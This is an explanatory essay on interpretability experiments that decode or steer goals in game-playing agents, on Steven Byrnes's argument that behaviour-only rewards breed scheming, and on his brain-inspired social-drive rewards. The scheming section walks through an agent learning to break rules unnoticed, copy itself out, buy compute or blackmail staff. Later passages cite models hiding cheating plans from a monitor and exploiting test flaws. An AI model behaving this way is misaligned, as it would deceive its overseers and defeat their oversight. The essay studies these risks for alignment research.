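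## Experiments that read or change goals and plans inside trained agents

Writing a goal into a value function requires finding the right numbers in a trained network and knowing what changing them will do. Researchers have tried to do both with agents that play games. Their results are easy to overrate because reading an agent's goal, diverting the agent and giving it a new goal can all look like control.

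Suppose the delivery robot is on its way to number 12. Decoding its goal means using its network's internal numbers to work out that it is heading there. Redirecting it means changing those numbers so that it goes to number 30 on this trip. Replacing its goal means making it pursue something it didn't pursue before, and keep doing so without further interference.

A network's weights are numbers learned in training, and they stay the same until someone changes them. Its activations are the numbers it computes from each new observation. Most of the experiments below edit activations, so an edit's effect lasts only while the researchers keep applying it or, in a network with a memory, until later computation overwrites it.

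### A mouse and its imaginary cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined one of the mice that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese near the upper right corner of a maze. The mouse is a model-free agent with 3.5 million weights. When the cheese was elsewhere, it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose, three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. Cheese that was closer in a straight line attracted the mouse more, even after the researchers allowed for the number of steps needed to reach it. The mouse seems to have two goals, and seeing cheese nearby triggers one of them.

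The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations laid out like the maze. The researchers looked at these channels and found 11 that tracked the cheese. They then replaced the activations in those 11 channels with activations from other mazes. The mouse's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the mouse mainly, but not entirely, through the position of the cheese.

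Mini and colleagues next set a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value. The mouse often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They measured their control by the average probability per step that the mouse would follow the direct path to a chosen square. In small mazes it was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At those rates, the mouse would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move 1.3% or 2.6% of the time, although it could still arrive after backtracking. Squares far from its usual route to the corner were harder to target. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so the network must also track cheese in ways the researchers didn't find.

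These edits seem to have changed where the network represented the cheese more than how strongly the mouse pursued it. In another experiment, the researchers recorded how the activations differed with and without cheese in the maze, then subtracted that difference while the mouse was choosing its moves. The mouse became much less likely to go to the cheese, but the edit often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from it. Adding the difference did not make the mouse more likely to go to the cheese, as it should have if the difference controlled how strongly the mouse pursued cheese. In a planning agent, the equivalent would be closer to putting a false belief in the world model than to editing the learned objective.

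### Plans for pushing boxes

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays the game well without a built-in world model. Its network has a memory and runs three rounds of computation before each move.

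The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that predict something from a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Another predicted the agent's own path. Both did far better than similar probes given only the board, so the network had computed much of this information itself. When drawn as arrows, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. These routes became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving.

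Bush and colleagues then tried to change the agent's plans. They designed 25 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route and 25 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route, and used every design in eight orientations. The agent normally chose the short route. The researchers added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on that route, which they had to do at every step, and added its pattern for the desired direction at the start of the long route. The agent then walked the long route in 90–99% of levels, depending on which layer they edited, and pushed the box along it in 56–81%. Random patterns of similar size succeeded in 28–34% and 4–32% of levels, respectively, and results varied widely from one random pattern to another.

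Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test on the same kind of agent in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. They used difficult standard levels and tried to change individual steps of the agent's plans.

| What the edit tried to change | Average success | Success with at least one alternative |
|---|---|---|
| The direction in which a box moves | 49.3% | 82.5% |
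| The direction in which the agent moves | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| The next box | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| The next target | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The next target is the closest to a goal in this table, and the researchers could hardly influence it. The probe for the next box, in the row above, predicted it fairly well, scoring 74 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy, yet editing what the probe had found rarely changed the agent's behaviour. Decoding is weak evidence of control because a probe can detect information that the network contains but doesn't use in that form.

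When the researchers stopped enforcing a bad plan, the agent usually made a better one and followed it. We would expect this if they had changed its plan but not its objective. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest another possible reason, which is that they edited only one square at a time and left contradictory information about the other squares.

A year later, in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that they could read the plan without probes. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 hold parts of it. A high activation at a square means that a box or the agent will move from there in the direction that the channel represents. Erasing the information these channels carried over from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen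 plan channels. Editing the channels for box movements made the agent take a different action, chosen by the researchers, 86% of the time. The researchers found the same main features in four other networks they trained separately.

Researchers could also see how the network builds a plan. Some of its weights extend a route one square at a time, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. If the route runs into a wall, negative activations spread back along it and erase it. When two routes for a box conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker one.

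The researchers argue that these activations act as a learned value function that differs from the reward. The agent loses 0.1 points with each step, but the activations don't represent the length of a route. The agent prefers short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. The term "value function" is open to question, because the 2024 study looked for a representation of how good each plan was and found none.

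In the 2025 study, the researchers also multiplied by 1.4 the weights that extend routes, and the agent, which had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, solved a 40 × 40 level. An edit to the weights lasts, but this one changed how far the agent could plan, while the agent still put boxes on targets.

### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that, like AlphaZero, normally searches through possible continuations. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied whether its policy network, which on its own chooses a move without searching, had learned to look ahead internally. They used 22,500 puzzles that the network could solve and a weaker version couldn't.

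The network keeps separate activations for each square of the board. The researchers replaced the activations for one square with those from a slightly altered position and measured how much less likely the winning move became. The effect was unusually large for the square where the player's next move after the winning one would land. In one layer, the average effect for that square was enough to cut a 50% probability to 13%, compared with about 37% for the most influential unrelated square. A probe also predicted that later move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

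In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found evidence that the network compares different lines of play, which Jenner and colleagues did not test. When he disrupted the squares involved in one good line, the network often switched to another. He also found faint traces of moves up to the seventh in a sequence, counting both players' moves, although the results varied greatly with the type of position.

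Even a plan that researchers decode correctly may not determine what an agent does. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, stopping at an intermediate layer would have produced the winning move, but the full network chose a different one. The look-ahead was working normally, but later layers had shifted towards safe play, and 87% of these puzzles required a sacrifice.

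The researchers tested this explanation by steering the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats. They calculated the direction of the edit from ordinary positions and chose its strength on a separate set of puzzles. The edit recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it gained 519 solutions and lost 129, while random edits had much less effect. This comes closer to changing a preference than the imaginary cheese did, because one edit changed how the network weighed safety against attack in thousands of positions. But the network still aimed to win, and the researchers had to apply the edit every time it ran.

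Leela's network also estimates who will win. In 97% of the lost puzzles, it rated the position after the winning move above the position after the move it chose, so correcting its evaluation would not have helped. As with the CoinRun agents, the policy and the value function disagreed, and the policy determined the move. With search turned back on, Leela recovered these solutions if it had enough time, although the policy's bias slowed it down. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to control a planner through its evaluations, but it suggests that the policy's bias could still determine the move when the planner has little time to search.

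### Concepts that serve a fixed goal

Two studies of AlphaZero looked for concepts instead of planned moves. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) used probes to recover many human chess concepts from its network. They also used such concepts to predict its value function's output. Early in training, the value of the pieces on the board was the main predictor, while king safety and the pieces' freedom to move became important later. The researchers stress that their method finds correlations and can't show that AlphaZero uses these concepts to evaluate a position.

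In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people don't already have. They extracted patterns from its network and search, and kept those that were new compared with human games and that another AI system could learn from. Four grandmasters who were given puzzles based on these patterns found more of AlphaZero's moves after studying its solutions. In one position, most players would capture with a rook where the fighting is, but AlphaZero moves its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board.

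This is mildly encouraging for Byrnes's "giant unlabeled world-model" problem, since people could learn some entries they had no name for. But all these concepts concern ways to win. Schut and colleagues note that the final goal of AlphaZero's plans is the same in every position and only the intermediate goals vary. The rules of chess define winning, so nobody had to find that goal inside the network.

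### From game boards to planners

None of these experiments edited a reward model or value function that a planner then used to rate its plans, and none probed a learned world model like Dreamer's or MuZero's. They therefore provide only indirect evidence about proposals to edit a planner's objective.

An explicit planner should be easier to edit in one way, because its programmers know where its value function is, but its concepts may be much harder to find. Cheese, boxes and chess pieces all have positions, and these networks keep their activations in the layout of the board, so the researchers knew where to look. A concept like "the customer has the parcel" doesn't correspond to a square on a board. Guesses are also easier to check in games. Mini and colleagues could move the cheese and see which activations changed, but nobody can vary human flourishing while keeping the rest of the world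 the same.

The fact that most of these agents are model-free may matter less. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment. Their method offers the agent a choice between two goals and infers from its action which one is more likely to succeed. Many such choices reveal the probability P that an action leads to a given result, with an error of at most:

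√[2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Here n is the number of successive subgoals the agent can handle, and δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If P is 0.5, n is 51 and the agent matches the best possible one, the error is at most 0.1. If it succeeds only half as often, the limit rises to 0.14.

So a capable model-free agent may be more like a planner than its name suggests. But the proof assumes a finite environment that the agent can observe completely, and it doesn't show that the knowledge is in a separate part that someone could edit. The method also works by giving the agent known goals, so it can't be used to discover what an agent wants.

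### What a lasting replacement would require

These studies provide good evidence that researchers can decode plans in small agents, and fair evidence that they can redirect those plans. None of the studies shows that researchers can durably replace a goal. To show that, they would have to change an agent's weights or value function once and not intervene again. The agent would then have to pursue the new goal in unfamiliar situations, keep pursuing it after further learning, and not return to the old one.

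A maze edit that adds the same numbers to the network's activations at every step could in principle be made permanent, because it is equivalent to changing some of the network's constants. Mini and colleagues found that the cheese pattern from one maze could work in another. But they did not train the edited mouse further, and more training would probably undo the change if cheese still earned reward.

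In Brown and Young's maze experiments, retraining tended to add new preferences without removing the old ones. Agents trained on goals with a wider variety of colours and shapes later pursued more kinds of objects.

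## Rewards that depend on what the agent is thinking

The edits to game-playing agents mostly lasted only while the researchers kept applying them. Byrnes would rather control an agent through its reward function, which affects the agent for as long as it keeps learning. He wants that function to respond to what the agent is thinking as well as to what it does.

Nearly every reward function in the research literature is behaviour-only, which means it depends only on the agent's visible actions and the state of the world. Examples include a game score and the rating a reward model gives a chatbot's reply, since the reward model reads only the reply. Under such a function, an agent that tells the truth because it cares about honesty earns the same reward as one that tells the truth because it thinks people would catch a lie.

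### How rewarding good behaviour could teach concealment

In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes argues that behaviour-only rewards will eventually lead a capable agent to scheme. By this he means that it will pretend to cooperate while looking for chances to escape control. His argument has five steps:

1. An agent can't learn to follow rules without sometimes breaking them. When its overseers notice a breach, they give it a low reward.
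2. Overseers can't notice every breach, especially in borderline cases. Some breaches therefore go unpunished and get the agent something it wanted.
3. The rewards support "follow the rules" most of the time, but they support "follow the rules unless nobody will notice" every time.
4. Learning shifts the agent's desires towards whatever predicts reward best, so breaking rules unnoticed comes to seem good.
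5. A planner with foresight extends this to opportunities it has never had, such as secretly copying itself onto the internet. The copy could earn money, buy computing power or blackmail the laboratory's staff, which would help with almost anything the agent wanted.

Suppose a breach brings a reward of −10 if the overseers notice it and 8 if they don't, and they notice 90% of breaches. A value function that rates all breaches alike will settle at 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 8 = −8.2. That is 1.8 too high for the breaches they notice and 16.2 too low for the ones they miss. If the agent can tell in advance which breaches they will notice, it can remove both errors by rating those at −10 and the rest at 8. Raising the detection rate to 99% would make unnoticed breaches rarer, but the agent would still rate them at 8.

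An agent that can't predict its overseers can't tell the two cases apart, so it will keep avoiding all breaches. The argument therefore applies to agents that understand their overseers well. Byrnes also grants that the last step isn't certain, because reinforcement learning often misses effective strategies.

### Objections and concessions

Developers could try to detect more misconduct by using honeypots, which are fake opportunities to misbehave. Byrnes recommends them as a check but doesn't expect them to change what an agent wants. He imagines a prisoner who has been caught and harshly punished for several escape attempts. Then a riot leaves the guards dead and the front door open, and a bus is waiting outside to take the prisoners to a country that won't send them back. Anyone would expect this man to leave, because the punishments taught him which attempts fail but didn't stop him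 wanting to be free.

The comparison has a weakness, because the prisoner wanted freedom before anyone punished him. An agent that met convincing honeypots before its first successful breach might never come to like unnoticed breaches. Byrnes would have to answer that some small, borderline breaches will still succeed, and his argument then depends heavily on how early and how often they do.

Another objection is that learning favours simple rules, and "follow the rules" is simpler than a rule with an exception. Byrnes replies that game-playing agents learn exceptions easily. If a value function can learn that touching Pac-Man's ghosts is bad except when they turn blue, a more capable one can learn that breaking rules is bad except when nobody will notice. Simplicity might decide between two rules that earn equal reward, but here the rule with the exception earns more. After one critic objected,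 Byrnes did withdraw a suggestion that an agent unable to form complicated preferences couldn't be dangerous.

The objection that most changed Byrnes's argument was about overseers who improve along with the agent. Byrnes had described a gradual progression from small faults to serious ones, in which flattery becomes manipulation and failing to mention something becomes hiding evidence. A commenter replied that AI assistants could help people catch the small faults, and would only need to be good enough that the agent couldn't systematically exploit them. The commenter also complained that Byrnes assumed hostile AI systems would have perfect abilities while helpful ones would have flaws.

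Byrnes called this a valid counterargument and rewrote the passage. He now accepts that good assistants might keep a comparably powerful agent from sliding far, but he still maintains that the agent would want to escape if it were sure of getting away with it. Similarly, a child who enjoys climbing hills may want to go to outer space. Adults can easily keep him off a rocket, but to keep him from wanting to go, they would have to stop him from ever enjoying heights.

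Byrnes counts an agent as scheming even if it never finds an opportunity it trusts and so always cooperates, which makes the argument's conclusion less alarming. Whether such an agent does any harm depends on how well people can limit its opportunities.

The same commenter pointed out that training rewards only what happens within a limited time, so it would favour seizing power only if that led to reward within that time. The commenter thought this justified saying only that scheming might happen, not that the approach was doomed. Byrnes answered that a human-like planner isn't limited by the length of its training, giving the example of his ten-year-old son, who has a 30-year career plan. Byrnes set aside short-horizon methods such as MONA as too limiting.

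Critics also point out that developers routinely train chatbots on human feedback, yet the chatbots don't seem to want to copy themselves and launch coups. Byrnes replies that chatbots get most of their abilities from predicting text, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback is weak. If developers let it run too far, the model tends to produce harmless nonsense, such as the word "bean" over and over. A powerful planner with an equally flawed reward would pursue strange goals intelligently. He is more worried about training on tasks with checkable answers, which by 2025, when he was writing, had already produced models that lie and cheat.

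### The brain's reward function

People often behave well when nobody is watching, and Byrnes thinks this is because their reward function responds to their thoughts. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, starts out knowing almost nothing and builds a person's knowledge and desires over a lifetime. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows largely innate rules. It contains the reward function, which makes pain bad and eating when hungry good.

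The steering subsystem has to respond to ideas it can't contain. An article in the magazine Asterisk gives the example of someone who feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of a scientist they admire. The feeling depends on innate machinery, but evolution couldn't have built in the concept of a scientist. That concept is in the learned world model, unlabeled and in a different place in each brain.

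Byrnes's solution is a set of small learned circuits that he calls short-term predictors. Each one takes a person's current thoughts as input and learns to predict one reaction of the steering subsystem, such as a racing heart. The prediction goes back to the steering subsystem and can set off the reaction. The reward function can then respond to a thought without having to interpret it, and Byrnes regards the predictors as a rudimentary interpretability tool.

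### Why closing your eyes doesn't help

Byrnes's simplest example, in *Social drives 1* (2025), is a fear of spiders. The brainstem has an innate detector for things that look like large spiders, but it works only when one is in view. Suppose that seeing a spider gives a reward of −10, and that a predictor that has learned from earlier sightings responds to the thought of a nearby spider with a reward of −6. The predicted fear should be weaker because, as Byrnes says in the discussion under *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, the actual spider would be worse.

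| Situation | Reward from the detector alone | Reward with the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| You see the spider | −10 | −10 |
| You close your eyes, knowing it is still there | 0 | −6 |
| You leave, knowing it is no longer near you | 0 | 0 |

With the detector alone, you would learn to close your eyes, because that works as well as leaving and takes less effort. The predictor gives you a reason to leave.

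This works only if the predictor doesn't unlearn the fear. If it kept updating while your eyes were closed, each moment without a visible spider would count as evidence that the thought was a false alarm, and the fear would fade. Byrnes suggests that the steering subsystem may accept the prediction as its own reaction, which would confirm the fear. The brain may also set the learning rate to zero when you aren't paying attention to what you see.

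In both cases the fear can persist after it stops being useful. Byrnes uses the same mechanism to explain why someone can still fear harmless garden spiders after thousands of encounters, and may need carefully designed exposure therapy to recover.

### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

Byrnes thinks compassion works in a similar way. Innate detectors respond to faces, voices and other signs of a person, and a predictor learns to recognize thoughts about people. When either is active, the brain briefly stops attending to its own bodily feelings. Any feeling that comes to mind then is probably one the person associates with someone else. Another predictor, which learned from the person's own pleasure and pain, then estimates how the other person feels.

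The resulting reward is roughly:

reward = importance × friendliness × how pleased the other person seems

Friendliness is positive for friends and negative for enemies. Importance depends on how much seems to be at stake in dealing with the person. The reward is the product of these two numbers and a score for how the person seems to feel. Suppose a neighbour, your boss and a hated rival all seem distressed, with a score of −5 each. If the neighbour has an importance of 0.4 and a friendliness of 1, your reward is −2. If your boss has the same friendliness but an importance of 1, it is −5. If the rival has an importance of 1 and a friendliness of −1, it is 5, which is the pleasure people take in an enemy's misfortune. Byrnes would leave negative friendliness out of an AI, or keep it very weak.

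He uses "Sympathy Reward" to mean the pleasure or pain of thinking that a friend feels good or bad, and "Approval Reward" when the friend's feelings are about you. He thinks one circuit produces both. When someone makes eye contact, they are thinking about you just when you are most sensitive to their feelings, so you learn to want them to think well of you. In *Social drives 2* (2025), he argues that this leads people to seek credit, avoid blame and follow the norms of those they admire.

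Imagining how impressed a friend would be gives a weaker version of Approval Reward, even when no one else is present. Byrnes guesses that some people do this 10,000 times a day, often without noticing. He thinks this is where pride comes from.

Byrnes needs both drives because Sympathy Reward alone could be disastrous. A powerful agent that only wanted people to feel good might strap everyone to tables and drip heroin into them. Pride counteracts this because it depends on how one is behaving now, not only on how things turn out. He notes that people can care how they would look to a cartoon character, which gives them no reason to brainwash the character into liking them.

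### Caring about people who are absent

*Reward Function Design* (2025) includes a thought experiment in which an all-powerful being offers Byrnes a button each day. On the first day, pressing it would protect 100,000 people from HIV but put a speck of dust in the eye of a distant alien he could never otherwise affect or hear from, and he would press it. By the tenth day, pressing it would get his spouse a small bubble tea but destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens. He would refuse, even though nobody would ever find out.

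An agent rewarded only for its behaviour might learn to accept such offers, because unnoticed breaches go unpunished. Byrnes refuses because the thought of the aliens suffering is immediately painful. His innate detectors have never responded to these aliens, and perhaps never would, since he imagines that they have no faces and communicate by gurgling. He cares about them only because the thought of them resembles thoughts about people.

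But experience could teach his brain the difference. If the predictor that recognizes thoughts about people kept learning when he was alone, every thought about a friend abroad would count as a mistake, because no face or voice was there to confirm it. His concern would fade, as the fear of the spider would. Byrnes proposes that this predictor learns only when the innate detectors find a person present. Otherwise, it still responds to thoughts but doesn't update. Byrnes's dilemma over updating desires calls for this kind of selective pause, although he says it is only part of the explanation.

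### What neuroscience supports

The evidence is stronger for the general division of the brain than for the circuits behind compassion. The Asterisk article, by a neuroscientist sympathetic to Byrnes, reviews some of the findings. Mammals have a mostly innate visual system, the superior colliculus, that quickly detects faces, motion and threats. In mice, a disproportionate share of the brain's cell types is in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had stored many specialized instructions there. Researchers have also identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and drive the animal to seek company.

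Songbirds provide the best evidence that reward can depend on something inside the animal. A young bird memorizes an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note is closer to or further from the memorized version. When the bird sings to a mate, its brain suppresses these error signals.

None of this shows that thoughts about other people trigger reward in the way Byrnes describes. Rats will free a trapped companion they feel friendly towards, but he points out that they might do so because they find a happy squeak rewarding. He calls the division into two subsystems "rock-solid in my mind" but considers his specific social circuits speculative. As far as he knows, nobody has yet identified the neurons for friend and enemy. A May 2026 version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* still presents the account as a sketch. Some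 neuroscientists also object to describing the brain as a reinforcement learner, though part of the dispute is over how broadly to define the term.

Beren Millidge has argued that empathy needs no special circuit, because a brain that learns to predict its own rewards will naturally respond to other people's situations as if they were its own. Byrnes disagrees in *Against empathy-by-default*. He points out that brains easily learn different feelings about similar things, such as tofu and feta, so a learner should soon discover that someone else's stubbed toe doesn't cause it any pain.

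Psychologists at the University of Southern California found that people came to care more about someone whose joy was linked to their own rewards. According to USC Dornsife, the effect lasted after the rewards stopped. But the participants already had ordinary human drives, so the study can't show whether an agent without them would develop empathy.

### From the brain to source code

Byrnes argues that these drives are worth copying because people sometimes care about others who can neither reward nor punish them, so at least one reward function can produce such care. Designers could also use centuries of experience with how human motives fail.

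*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* lists what programmers would need. The agent must have concepts of human emotions that the reward function can recognize. Programmers might find these concepts in its world model after it has watched many videos of people, or they might give the agent emotions of its own and let it learn the concepts from those. The agent must also use these concepts when it thinks about people, so programmers would add detectors for faces and speech and perhaps reward it for attending to them. Finally, people would talk to the agent and react to what it does, so it could learn what they approve of.

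As of late 2026, nobody appears to have built an agent with these drives, even in a toy environment. One commenter on Byrnes's argument has suggested a first experiment, in which an agent learns to use information but must ignore some of it. An example is a programming agent that sometimes glimpses the tests. Researchers could vary a penalty on thoughts that start out associated with cheating and see when the agent cheats anyway.

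### Innate drives or culture?

Copying human innate drives into an AI may achieve little if people learn most of their morality from culture. Millidge points out that before the 18th century very few people had anything like the utilitarian concern for all suffering, though their innate drives were presumably the same as ours. Some people now feel this concern deeply, and he thinks they came to it through reasoning and repeated exposure to the idea.

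Byrnes replies that innate drives determine which parts of a culture people take up. For example, thirteen-year-olds copy the norms of seventeen-year-olds and ignore those of forty-year-olds, because they want the older teenagers' approval. He also argues that every moral movement draws on something people already find motivating, such as compassion, spite or indignation, which is why no movement campaigns for trees to have an even number of leaves.

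This explains well why people absorb culture, but it doesn't show that the drives are sufficient. People who lived contentedly with slavery had the same drives, so an agent with them could learn to admire the wrong people. Programmers would have one advantage over parents because they could choose whose approval the agent wants.

Another critic argued that if a fairly simple innate reward function can produce human values, many other simple functions probably could too. Byrnes responded with the example of AlphaZero, whose reward function is very short but would train the system to be an expert at losing if its sign were reversed.

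### Thoughts that escape the reward

A reward that depends on an agent's thoughts can still make the agent less safe. Curiosity rewards an agent for encountering something new to it, so the reward depends on what the agent already knows. Researchers used curiosity to help agents succeed at Montezuma's Revenge, a video game where ordinary rewards are rare. Byrnes says curiosity makes alignment harder because it also gives the agent a desire for novelty, which may conflict with what its designers want.

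Rewarding thoughts may also teach an agent to disguise them. A commenter pointed out that Byrnes's argument seems to apply to any imperfect method of reading an agent's thoughts. If the reward function checks for an internal sign of sincerity, the agent can learn to produce the sign without being sincere. Byrnes partly agreed, and said he still had to work out whether and how the argument fails for some thought-dependent rewards.

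People already avoid their own Sympathy Reward. Because another person's suffering is unpleasant to think about, they look away, decide the sufferer is an enemy or unimportant, or persuade themselves that the person is fine. Byrnes thinks pride in being compassionate, involuntary attention and other social drives often prevent this. His argument about the paper moon doesn't rule out such avoidance, because people rarely plan to look away. Training could produce the same habit in an agent.

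Experiments with language models give some support to this worry. When training penalized models for writing out plans to cheat, some learned to omit the plans but kept cheating. This result may not apply to Byrnes's predictors, which would read internal concepts that are harder to change than written reasoning. But it shows that training against a monitor can make the monitor less useful.

### Human drives without a human life

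The drives that Byrnes wants to copy have only operated in creatures with human bodies, living at human speed among others of roughly equal power. He warns that they may lead to different behaviour in an AI. Its person detector might fail to recognise some people or mistake teddy bears for people. A more intelligent agent might also find ways to get approval that no human could, such as altering people's brains to make them admire it more intensely.

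Byrnes went back and forth on whether good behavior depends on some chance of being caught. When he is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures someone catching him and feels ashamed. A superintelligence might make getting caught so implausible that it never pictured it. People with unchecked power over others often behave badly, and powerful people tend to surround themselves with flatterers.

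On the other hand, he notices that he worries about lying even to people who wouldn't mind, and that annoying someone hardly bothers him when he is sure he is right. He concludes that he mostly fears failing to be the honest person he takes pride in being. He thinks such pride can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if it develops in the right way.

If an agent simply wants a person called Hugh to approve of it, it may learn to seem honest, since Hugh's approval always depends on how the agent seems to him. Byrnes prefers to start from something the agent enjoys for its own sake. Someone who loves wine may come to admire other wine lovers and take pride in being a connoisseur. Similarly, an agent that disliked confusion and enjoyed understanding might come to admire people who explain things clearly and take pride in being truthful.

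He admits that nobody would invent such a roundabout scheme without the human example, and that it sounds like how his own mind works. In the discussion of *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), he said he had "strong concerns" that Approval Reward wouldn't work in AGI, but no proof that it couldn't.

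## How far language-model agents share this structure

Byrnes designed his proposals for a kind of AI that nobody has built. The agents that companies sell today are large language models that can act. Van Duijn and colleagues define such an agent as a language model plus a harness. The harness is ordinary code that writes the model's prompts, runs tools such as a web browser, and keeps the model reasoning, acting and observing until it finishes the task.

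| Part | A planner such as TD-MPC2 | A typical language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A separate network that predicts the result of an action | Knowledge spread through the language model's weights |
| Reward function | A rule that scores each step in training | Automatic checks of finished work, or ratings from a reward model, in training |
| Value function | A network that the agent consults when it plans | Often none |
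| Policy | A network that suggests actions | The language model itself |
| Planning | Numerical scores for imagined sequences of actions | Written reasoning |
| Goal | Whatever the reward model and value function rate highly | An instruction in words, plus any tendencies left by training |

Pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text that people wrote, gives it both knowledge and habits of behaviour. To predict how a doctor answers a worried patient, it has to learn some medicine and also how doctors talk to patients. Unlike Dreamer 4, which learned to predict video before it learned to imitate players, a language model learns its knowledge and habits at the same time and in the same weights, so there is no obvious way to replace the habits and keep the knowledge.

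Language models undergo reinforcement learning after pretraining. The news site Transformer, in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026), attributes much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use to training on tasks whose answers a program can check, but most of the models' knowledge still comes from pretraining. On one view, pretraining gives a model many possible ways to behave and reinforcement learning selects among them. On this view, any goal is only implicit in the selected behaviour.

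Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, has the model write several answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average, so it doesn't need a value function. It then makes the above-average answers more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose a model writes eight programs, and the two that pass the tests earn a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25, so the two successes are 0.75 above it and the six failures are 0.25 below. Every part of a successful program gets the same credit, including any trick that exploited flaws in the tests. This method leaves no value function in which anyone could give "human flourishing" a high value. PPO does train a value function, but the finished model chooses its words without using it, much as the CoinRun agents chose their moves without using theirs.

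### What a capable agent must know

A language model has no separate world model, but a theorem by Richens and colleagues suggests that a capable enough language model contains the equivalent in its weights.

The paper's agent receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals or a choice between two sequences. For example, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. For every goal with up to n subgoals, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The environment must be finite and fully visible, its rules must stay the same, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other.

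An agent's choices between goals can reveal a probability. Suppose a lift button works 70% of the time. An outsider asks the agent to press it 50 times and to choose between two goals, that the button works at most k times or that it works more than k times. The agent indicates its choice with its first action. A perfect agent picks "more than k" when k is 34 and "at most k" when k is 35. Since it switches at 35 out of 50, the outsider can infer a probability of 0.7.

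The estimates improve as the agent masters longer goals, but they can still be poor for rare events. If an action causes an accident once in 1,000 tries, the model recovered from an agent that perfectly pursues goals with up to 51 subgoals could be wrong by 0.006, six times the true probability. A very capable agent could therefore lack an accurate model of some rare disasters. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent whose goals depend only on the immediate result of its next action need not learn any of these probabilities.

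An experiment tested a simplified version of the method in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply, but the recovered models were still accurate on average.

The experimenter supplies the goals from outside, as a user does with a prompt, so the theorem doesn't imply that the agent has a separate objective that someone could edit. The theorem also assumes that the agent competently pursues whatever goal it receives, which is often in doubt for a trained language model.

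The result may still help with oversight, because someone who had extracted an agent's world model could simulate its plans and check the predicted outcomes before letting it act. Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind recommend research on extracting such models at scale. They point out that the models should become more accurate as agents get better at long-term goals, which is when reward hacking becomes a greater concern. But the proof doesn't cover agents that see only part of their surroundings, as real agents do.

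### World models written in words

Many language-model agents still react to each observation without explicitly predicting what their actions will do. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews efforts to add such predictions. A text world model takes the current state and a possible action, such as clicking a link, and writes out the expected result. Developers can train a language model to do this, prompt an existing one, or have a language model write a program that simulates the environment. The agent can then compare actions before taking them or practise on simulated experience, as Dreamer does.

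In structured text environments, such as simulated households, trained models predict the next state correctly about 99% of the time. If errors were independent, a 50-step prediction would have about a 60% chance of being entirely correct. Web pages are harder to predict because they are long and a click may change only a few items, so some models describe only the change. This works well for choosing the next few actions, but one study found that these descriptions lost accuracy fastest as plans got longer.

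People can read and correct a text world model, which they can't do with MuZero's hidden states. But a text description can leave out important details, such as whether a parcel reported as "delivered" was left in a hedge.

*Aligning Agentic World Models via Knowledgeable Experience Learning* (Ren, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes WorldMind, an agent that writes rules to correct its predictions. When the result of an action contradicts the agent's prediction, a language model works out why and adds a rule to a list, such as that the agent must walk to a container before putting anything in it. The agent also saves useful procedures from its successes. With GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, WorldMind completed 50.8% of the household tasks in one benchmark, compared with 41.6% for a standard agent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a stronger model, completed 61.2% without WorldMind, so a better language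 model made more difference than the written rules.

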